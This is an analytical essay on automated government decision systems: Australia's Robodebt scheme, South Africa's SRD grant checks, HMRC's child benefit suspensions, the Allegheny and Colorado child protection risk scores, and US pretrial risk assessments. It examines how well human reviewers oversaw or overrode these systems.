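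Suppose a cook earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. To calculate the debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150), or A$425.

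| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The cook owes nothing, but the scheme calculates a debt of 13 × A$425, or A$5,525. Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to about A$6,078.

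Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't cancel the error, because the program gives her no credit for benefit she never claimed. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. A man on benefit all year who earned A$300 in each of 13 fortnights without reporting it would have received A$975 too much. His average income is A$150 a fortnight, which is within the free allowance, so the program calculates no debt.

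Income averaging works if the employer gives exact dates and pays the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that these conditions are unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

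### Who had to disprove the debt

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to look more closely. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person, and one phone call would probably have been enough to clear the cook. If contacting the person didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

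Robodebt could raise a debt from a person's tax figure without confirmation from that person or their employer. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The planned savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases.

This reversed the burden of proof. The program averaged the income and raised a debt if someone didn't respond, gave an explanation the department did not accept, or agreed with the tax figure. The cook could log on, see that her employer had reported A$26,000, and confirm it because it was true, with no warning on the screen that doing so would trigger the debt.

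To disprove a debt, people could need payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had said they needed to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number to make people respond online.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to the commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, these results implied that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would raise debts that were probably wrong. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

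An agency can reasonably ask people to explain evidence against them, but the annual income figure was poor evidence of an overpayment. The same A$26,000 could reflect a steady job, a seasonal one or a year with six months of unemployment. The departments argued that they averaged income only when people had not provided better information. But a person's failure to reply did not make the annual figure better evidence, particularly if the letter had gone to an old address.

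### Staff who saw the errors

Some compliance officers still worked on these cases, and several recognised the problem. Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A whistleblower later said officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied.

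These officers had the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an effective reviewer needs, but not the power to act on it. By contrast, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can overrule their program's risk score.

Targets further weakened the remaining checks. According to *Robodebt royal commission Centrelink worker bombshell*, a compliance officer named Simpson told the commission that an office spreadsheet ranked staff by how many calls they made and debts they raised. Managers told him and his colleagues that it was not their role to question policy. An officer there who spent an afternoon establishing that the cook owed nothing would have dropped in the ranking.

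Simpson's evidence concerns one workplace, but it is consistent with the commission's finding that senior managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. Karen Harfield, who had been in charge of compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more reviews (*Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, The New Daily, 2022). These targets came from a public budget, unlike the commercial targets at issue with nH Predict, a program used to decide how long American insurers pay for older patients' care.

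Keeping more officers on the scheme would therefore have achieved little without changes to their instructions and targets. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, but the false debts continued.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser said that it was not. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a document that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

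By 3 March the warning had disappeared from the proposal for cabinet. The new document didn't mention averaging, said no legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had been resolved.

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of people with demonstrably false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging and withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. The department then told him, falsely, that Human Services had changed the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. His April 2017 report accepted that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited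 it as proof when people objected.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, but debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made it hard to work out what had happened. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal these decisions. It corrected the individual debts but kept using the formula, which could make the same error in thousands of other cases. The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings, so people with identical debts could not learn that others had already won.

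A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 again said that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The scheme began to collapse only when two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to avoid a ruling. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government conceded the second case and announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on tax data alone.

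### Distress and deaths

Robodebt's formula did not account for how a debt would affect the person who received it. Collection was also largely automatic. Human Services withheld part of people's current benefits, took tax refunds, used debt collectors, and generated most of its orders to seize money without manual work. The commission describes families receiving demands at Christmas and young people driven to despair.

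Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died after receiving debt notices, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so it is unclear how many of these people would have lived without the scheme. But their deaths gave the departments an urgent reason to check whether the debts were correct. The departments may have held internal reviews after individual deaths, but neither began a substantive review of the false debts in response.

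Centrelink could mark a vulnerable person's file, which might have spared some people an online demand for money. The commission recommended that staff speak to the person before removing such a marker, and that no marker expire automatically. It also wanted the agency to record anything that might make it hard for someone to respond to a compliance check. These changes would help only if the marker changed how the agency handled the case, for instance by requiring a phone call before raising a debt.

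### Who answered for the harm

The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund debts based on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. The Federal Court approved a further A$112 million in a class action settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

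The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024 and won a better one. The court approved an additional A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The first payments were expected before the end of 2026, about seven years after the scheme stopped, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. All of this money is public, so the settlement does not penalise the people who designed or defended Robodebt.

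The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) identifies them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Wilson had raised concerns about averaging before the scheme began.

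The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Morrison, and did not refer anyone for criminal charges. Felicity de Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

Morrison had told the royal commission that his department left the legal concerns out of the cabinet proposal. Asked why he had not found out how they were resolved, he replied, "I was satisfied that the department had done their job", as The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reported. Ministers have to rely on officials for legal advice, but Morrison had a specific reason to ask because he had signed a document three weeks or less before the warning disappeared. The anti-corruption body was deciding only whether his conduct was corrupt, a much narrower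 question than whether he had been careful enough.

The blame for Robodebt first fell on the people it affected, not on the nearest operator, as in the accidents that led Elish to describe a moral crumple zone. The 10 per cent penalty was based on the assumption that these people had failed to report a change in income, and ministers defended the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. Officials came under scrutiny years later, mostly for deceiving other officials. The anti-corruption findings concern what Withnell and Wilson told colleagues and an investigator, not the harm to people with false debts.

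In August 2024, Parliament passed a law confirming that the public service commissioner can investigate and make findings about former agency heads, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Without that power, an agency head could escape such findings by leaving office.

The royal commission also wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules. A separate body would audit the systems for fairness and accuracy. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia. The commission had asked it only to "consider" the framework and the auditor, so accepting those recommendations did not commit the government to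 creating either. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026.

Publishing the rules would have helped, because anyone with the formula could have worked through the cook's case and found the error. A new law would not be enough, since Robodebt had no basis in existing law. An auditor could also fail, as the Ombudsman did, if departments withheld documents. The commission therefore recommended that departments and their staff be legally required to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

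### South Africa counts a deposit as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with incomes below R625 a month. About 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The social security agency checks their bank accounts every month.

Robodebt got the timing of income wrong. The South African check uses the right month but can count other money as income. Suppose an unemployed woman borrows R650 from her sister. The loan isn't income, but the deposit takes her over the limit, so she loses that month's R370 payment.

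In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional. He objected to the online-only application and the bank and database checks, and ordered the government to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income. He also found that officials had stayed within budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", as quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). His finding is in one way harsher than the Australian commission's, because he treated excluding eligible people as a purpose of the design.

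The government says it is doing due diligence to keep ineligible people from receiving the grant. The National Treasury also argues that relief for immediate need should depend on what a person has that month. Bizcommunity's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* gives the Treasury's example of someone who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next, and who would qualify only in the second month. This argument is fair for gifts but much weaker for loans, which the Treasury also wants to count.

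The Treasury's other defence is cost. It estimates that paying the present grant to 16.8 million people would cost R70.6 billion a year, about twice what the grant cost in March 2025. The government put the cost of the full High Court order at up to R139 billion, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. A government with limited money may have to refuse some poor people, but it could do so openly with a stricter rule instead of using a faulty check that excludes people partly by chance.

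Roberts (2026) reports that the campaigners who brought the case say the databases have an error rate of 33 per cent and officials reject 99 per cent of appeals. If the databases are wrong that often, one would expect far more than one appeal in 100 to succeed. The high rejection rate alone would prove little, since most of the original refusals might be correct.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Its judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or internet access. The court had not ruled by late November.

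### Britain stops child benefit because of travel data

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to 6.9 million families, most of whom have to live in the UK to qualify. In 2025 it used flight records to look for parents who had left the country. It suspended 23,794 claims and asked the claimants to prove they still lived in the UK.

A pilot in 2024 had gone well, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who were evidently still working in Britain. Of the claims HMRC then investigated, 61 per cent were ineligible. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use for the full launch were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The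 travel records also covered five years instead of the one year used in the pilot, which HMRC noticed only after the launch.

The flight records included trips that people had booked but never taken. One mother appeared to have flown while she was in hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. People in Northern Ireland were especially likely to be flagged because they could fly out of the UK and come home by road through the Republic of Ireland. Claimants who had travelled to most of Europe then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

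HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions. Staff had to act before each payment stopped, and they assessed the evidence before ending a claim. Staff were therefore involved in all 23,794 suspensions, but HMRC had removed the check that would have shown them which parents were still working in Britain.

The best-known figure for the error is the number of payments restored, not the number of parents found to be entitled. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC's permanent secretary, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in a letter that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants had their payments back by the end of December 2025. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59 per cent of the claimants (about 14,000) as eligible and 38 per cent as ineligible, with the rest undecided. Some of the restored payments probably went to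 people whose claims HMRC later ended. HMRC had also begun to accept confirmation of residence by telephone, so some of the 59 per cent may be ineligible.

HMRC's defence is stronger than Australia's was. Its data pointed to many genuine overpayments, and it estimates that the first launch saved £60 million. It argued beforehand that placing a small administrative burden on eligible parents was better than making every family reconfirm its claim. It also notes that few people complained and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 claimants. The low payout is weak evidence of low harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and many may not have tried.

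HMRC also responded much faster than the Australian government, which kept Robodebt running for almost three years after its errors became front-page news. Within about a month of the problems emerging, HMRC had stopped new enquiries, apologised and brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments automatically. By the end of December it had finished 93 per cent of the cases in which it found the parent eligible.

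When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it restored the initial payroll check and gave parents a month to respond before stopping their money. Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £108 for four weeks. Paying that amount to each of the roughly 9,000 ineligible claimants in the first launch would have cost about £1 million, compared with estimated savings of £60 million. With the same four extra weeks, about 14,000 eligible families could have kept their income while they found the paperwork.

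## The Allegheny child protection score and the staff who can overrule it

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report of child neglect a risk score. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. Unlike Robodebt's compliance officers, they can overrule the automated result. In the tool's first year and a half, a fault caused it to display wrong scores for some reports, which let researchers check whether staff followed the wrong scores.

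### From a phone call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse as the state defines it. Most reports allege neglect instead, such as a home without heating or a parent too drunk to look after a baby, and the county decides which of these to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) puts neglect reports at about 85 per cent of the reports in its data. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the Allegheny scoring tool, under contract to the county.

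Before the county began using the tool in August 2016, call screeners could look up a family's records but had little guidance on how to use them. Screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

The screener records the allegation, looks up everyone named in the report and runs the tool. The tool uses the child's birth record and county records of earlier child protection reports, court cases, time in jail and behavioural health care. Race is not an input. For each child in the household, the tool predicts the chance that a court will order the child removed from home within two years. It converts that chance into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

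If the score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the form defaults to an investigation. Dismissing the report then requires a supervisor's approval. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the form defaults to no investigation, but the screener can choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval. Other reports have no default. In an early study that the county cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations.

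These rules make it harder to drop an investigation than to add one. That suits a county that fears missing a child in danger. But an unnecessary investigation also does harm, because a stranger questions the family, and sometimes the children's teachers and relatives, about whether the home is safe. The investigator never sees the score.

### What only the screener hears

The records describe the family's past, but only the screener hears what the caller says is happening now and can ask how the caller knows. Economists call this private information, and it is the main reason a person can improve on a score that predicts well.

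Suppose 1,000 families have the same score, and courts will remove a child from 140 of them within two years. Based on the score alone, each family's risk is 14 per cent. Callers mention a small child alone at night in 84 of the 140 removal cases and in 86 of the other 860. When a screener hears this, the family's risk is 84 ÷ (84 + 86), or 49 per cent. When she doesn't, it is 56 ÷ (56 + 774), or about 7 per cent.

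However, the information has to be new. The score already includes the father's time in jail, so if the screener raises her estimate because of it, she counts it twice and her override will probably make the decision worse.

The score also differs from the legal test for maltreatment. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) explains that the designers wanted screening to focus on the risk of future harm rather than on whether the current report meets the definition of maltreatment. A mother with a long record could score 19 after a call that alleges nothing that legally qualifies as neglect.

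Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match it. This fits the idea that caseworkers have information the score lacks, but people can also justify a decision after making it. To judge whether the departures were sound, researchers need cases where they know the score was wrong.

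### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny's scoring system made some database queries return zero, so a parent with three earlier reports might appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

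| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory, but not mandatory on the correct score | 57% |
| Displayed at 11 to 15, and the display was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed at 11 to 15, and the display was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff did not follow the display blindly, or the figures would be the same within each pair of rows. They rejected 43 per cent of the false mandatory flags, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory flags, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. They were much better at correcting for scores that were too low. When a score was too high, they corrected for it noticeably only at the top of the scale.

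The "correct" score is only the one the tool should have displayed, and it may still have been wrong about the child. The county's later decisions help to settle whether it was, because investigators didn't know the scores. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in only 15 per cent of the rest.

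The staff had not simply ignored the tool. After the launch they still investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct score made an investigation mandatory. The displayed score may not explain all of this rise, because staff investigated these reports at about the same rate even when it was far too low. Perhaps having a tool built from the records led them to read the records more closely.

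Screeners could still open the county's database, where the earlier reports appeared correctly, so De-Arteaga and her colleagues could explain the result without relying on private information from the caller. The database gave screeners a second way to improve on the score, by catching mistakes in its inputs. But most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so it is unclear how staff would manage with a tool that was often badly wrong.

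### Racial gaps with and without the staff

About half of Allegheny County's neglect reports involve a Black child, although 13.5 per cent of its population is Black. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those the score alone would have produced, and found that the staff's were less racially unequal. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with better data from the county.

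| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The new data also changed the result on accuracy. The original paper found the score alone more accurate than the staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. In the second analysis the staff were ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

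Under the hypothetical rule, the county would investigate every child in the high-risk group, or 58 per cent of all children, well above the share that staff investigated. If it had investigated only the mandatory group, about 26 per cent of children, the rates would have been 32.5 per cent for Black children and 20.8 per cent for white children. That gap of 11.7 points is smaller than the hypothetical rule's but still wider than the gap under the staff's decisions, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the finding.

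Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the tool was never meant to work without people. They compare staff using the score with staff before 2016, counting reports instead of children. By this measure the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.9 points to about 7.6, and the gap in removals within three months roughly halved.

Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 or more, where the gap in investigations fell by 65 per cent. (The county's 2024 review quoted 83 per cent from an earlier draft.) The tool seems to have led staff to investigate high-risk white families whom they would previously have dismissed. The share of all reports that staff dismissed but that were followed by foster care within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children.

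Other changes in the county could have contributed to this before-and-after difference, and two of the three researchers disclose that they developed the tool. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, though the reduction among high scores lasted.

Even so, the two sets of findings are compatible. Staff narrowed the gap that the score alone would have produced, and the default for high scores reduced the disparity that arose when staff decided without the tool. The developers' reply is a fair defence of the tool as the county uses it, but in making it they also concede that the tool needs people.

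### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that such a score can protect children comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills ran the trial from November 2020 to March 2022 and reported it in *Better Together?* (2025). Their analysis, revised in February 2026, covers 4,681 children.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. One of them read the allegation aloud, and then someone looked up the score. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the program displayed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score most prominent, and the predicted chance of removal. It displayed nothing for the rest. A child with a score of 15 had a 14 per cent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 48 per cent chance. The score summarised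 history and did not use the current allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 per cent of cases.

Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to measure what happened to the children. Those whose social workers could see a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 visits per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment was also lower for these children, and chance would produce that gap just under 5 per cent of the time. The effect was largest among the worst-affected children, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

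The results on disparities are weaker. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with the statistical software. Without a score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and the score seems to have removed most of that difference. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

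Teams investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely than before to get a visit, so extra visits to those children don't explain why there were fewer injuries. The lack of extra visits is less surprising given that the county had already investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little.

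The teams chose better within each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on 6 per cent of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11 per cent when it had one. Teams with the score also talked more about siblings, custody, and what was new or had happened before. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the allegation. The researchers can't rule out that a reminder to consider the history would have had some of the same benefits.

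The law did not allow a trial arm in which the score alone determined whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated the results of one. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and that dismissing any child whom only the staff would have investigated did no harm. Even with this second assumption, which favours the score, the score alone did no better than staff using the score under realistic conditions. But the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the paper's claim that staff using the score would outperform the score alone is better supported for fairness than for children's safety. Using the score alone, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than when staff decided without it.

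### Removal, poverty and disability

Critics object that the tool predicts removal from home, which is a decision by officials as well as a sign of harm. A family that the county watches closely has more chances to have a child removed, and a child whose suffering nobody reports counts as safe. The developers chose removal in Colorado because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. In the trial's control group, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, across racial and income groups. This answers the objection well for Colorado, because the hospital data came from outside the child protection system. Removal is still not the same thing as harm, but the county's own web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now blurs the two by describing the score as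 the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

Another objection is that families who have used public services have longer county records than those who paid for private care. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, criticises the use of criminal and behavioural health records and argues that families can't escape their pasts when the score uses facts they can never change. The county answers that screeners had access to these records before the tool and used them inconsistently. De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that staff investigated high-scoring families at similar rates in rich and poor neighbourhoods. But poor families could still receive high scores more often than they should.

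Behavioural health records raise a related problem for parents with disabilities, including mental illness. If courts have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents in the past, a model could predict future removals accurately and still treat those parents unfairly. The county cites an independent ethics review that approved the tool, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods, but accuracy doesn't answer this objection. *The Number That Knocks*, from the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), reports that a federal disability discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 and has published no findings.

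Colorado's model leaves out disability as well as race, but still ranks children slightly better than Allegheny's did. Given one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, it gives the removed child the higher risk 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Allegheny's. The Colorado developers had far more past cases to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out disability, but it suggests that a model can be useful without it.

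### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still says it uses the tool. The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 but covers reports only up to September 2019, so it can't show how well screeners work with the tool now. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about race. By contrast, PMC Intelligence Desk reports that in 2026 the federal government offered US$6 million in grants for child welfare agencies to try predictive tools, including at the hotline stage.

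### Why these overrides helped

American judges can also overrule pretrial risk scores, and some of their overrides made outcomes worse, so discretion alone doesn't explain the good results at the two child protection agencies. Staff at both agencies learned the allegation before they saw the score, which let them form their own view. They could also check the original records. In Allegheny, an override needed a supervisor's approval, so a second person considered the most serious cases, but staff could still disagree with the score.

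The Colorado teams also knew that the score ignored the allegation itself, so they could consider the two together without counting anything twice. Their training included two examples. In one, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required the teams to investigate. In the other, a child had a long history but the current report fell below the legal standard.

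According to interviews described in the county's review, Allegheny's screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. In 2024, the county said it planned to give screeners better training and feedback on which of their overrides improved decisions. Without that feedback, a screener who dismisses a high-scoring report usually doesn't learn what happened to the child.

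Experience may matter most, since the staff who overrode the faulty scores in 2016 and 2017 had learned to read a family's records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues ask whether people who start work with the tool already in place will do as well. Ten years after its introduction, many of the county's screeners have probably never made these decisions without a score.

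## American judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) puts the number of jailed defendants, all legally presumed innocent, at nearly five million a year. Many judges see a risk score before deciding, and their overrides have a much poorer record than those of Allegheny's call screeners.

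Suppose police arrest a warehouse worker for shoplifting. If the judge releases him, he may miss his court date or commit another crime. If she keeps him in jail for three weeks, he may lose his job, and someone else will have to look after his daughter. The judge can release him on his promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, set bail, or detain him outright. If she sets bail higher than he can pay, he also stays in jail.

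### What the score leaves out

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known tools, uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and flags a high risk of violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

Such tools predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, March 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites scores of 64 to 73 per cent for six pretrial tools on the same ranking test on which Allegheny's tool scored 72 per cent.

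The score estimates the risk of misconduct before trial, so it doesn't account for the worker's job, his daughter or the harm that jail would do to him. If 100 defendants each have a 20 per cent risk of misconduct, jailing them all would prevent about 20 cases of misconduct and lock up about 80 people who would have caused no trouble. Whoever sets the cutoff for recommending detention has to decide whether that is worthwhile, because the score only estimates risk.

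Pretrial detention does large financial harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimate that releasing another 1,950 people a year in one city would restore about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 per person.

### The outcomes nobody observes

If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers can count misconduct only among the people judges release, a limitation they call the selective labels problem. They can't assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have jailed someone for a good reason the score omits, such as a threat to a witness.

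One solution is to compare strict judges with lenient ones. Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on shift, so both see similar defendants. The table shows three invented judges who each decide 1,000 cases.

| | Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70% | 11% |
| Middling judge | 80% | 12% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 13% |
| Estimate if a judge released everyone | 100% | 14% |

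The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 14 per cent. This is the estimated risk across all defendants, including those whom no judge released. It is also the misconduct rate a judge would see if she released people at random, whatever share she released.

Researchers can then repeat the exercise for only the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. Suppose an algorithm that released those 800 would have a misconduct rate of 10 per cent. The middling judge also released 800 people, and her rate was 12 per cent, so her choices were better than chance but worse than the algorithm's. Because the comparison holds the number of releases fixed, it doesn't penalise a judge for being generally lenient.

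The method depends on the line continuing as expected beyond the most lenient judge. But Angelova and colleagues calculate that without comparing judges, they could only place the share who do worse than the algorithm somewhere between 0 and 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained person.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues used this method on 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing of under five minutes. The report gave the scores and a recommendation, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer had raised.

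The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases, but the defendant went free in 54 per cent of those. Of the people it recommended releasing, 12 per cent stayed in jail because of judges' decisions.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than random release, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

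Overall, 15.9 per cent of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. The rate would have been lower, but the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested would have been higher. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were rearrested. If the judges had released all 100, about 15 would have. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 per cent for the detained defendants, so the judges seem to have jailed people who were less risky than those they released. The 9 per cent estimate is uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7 per cent would change it a lot.

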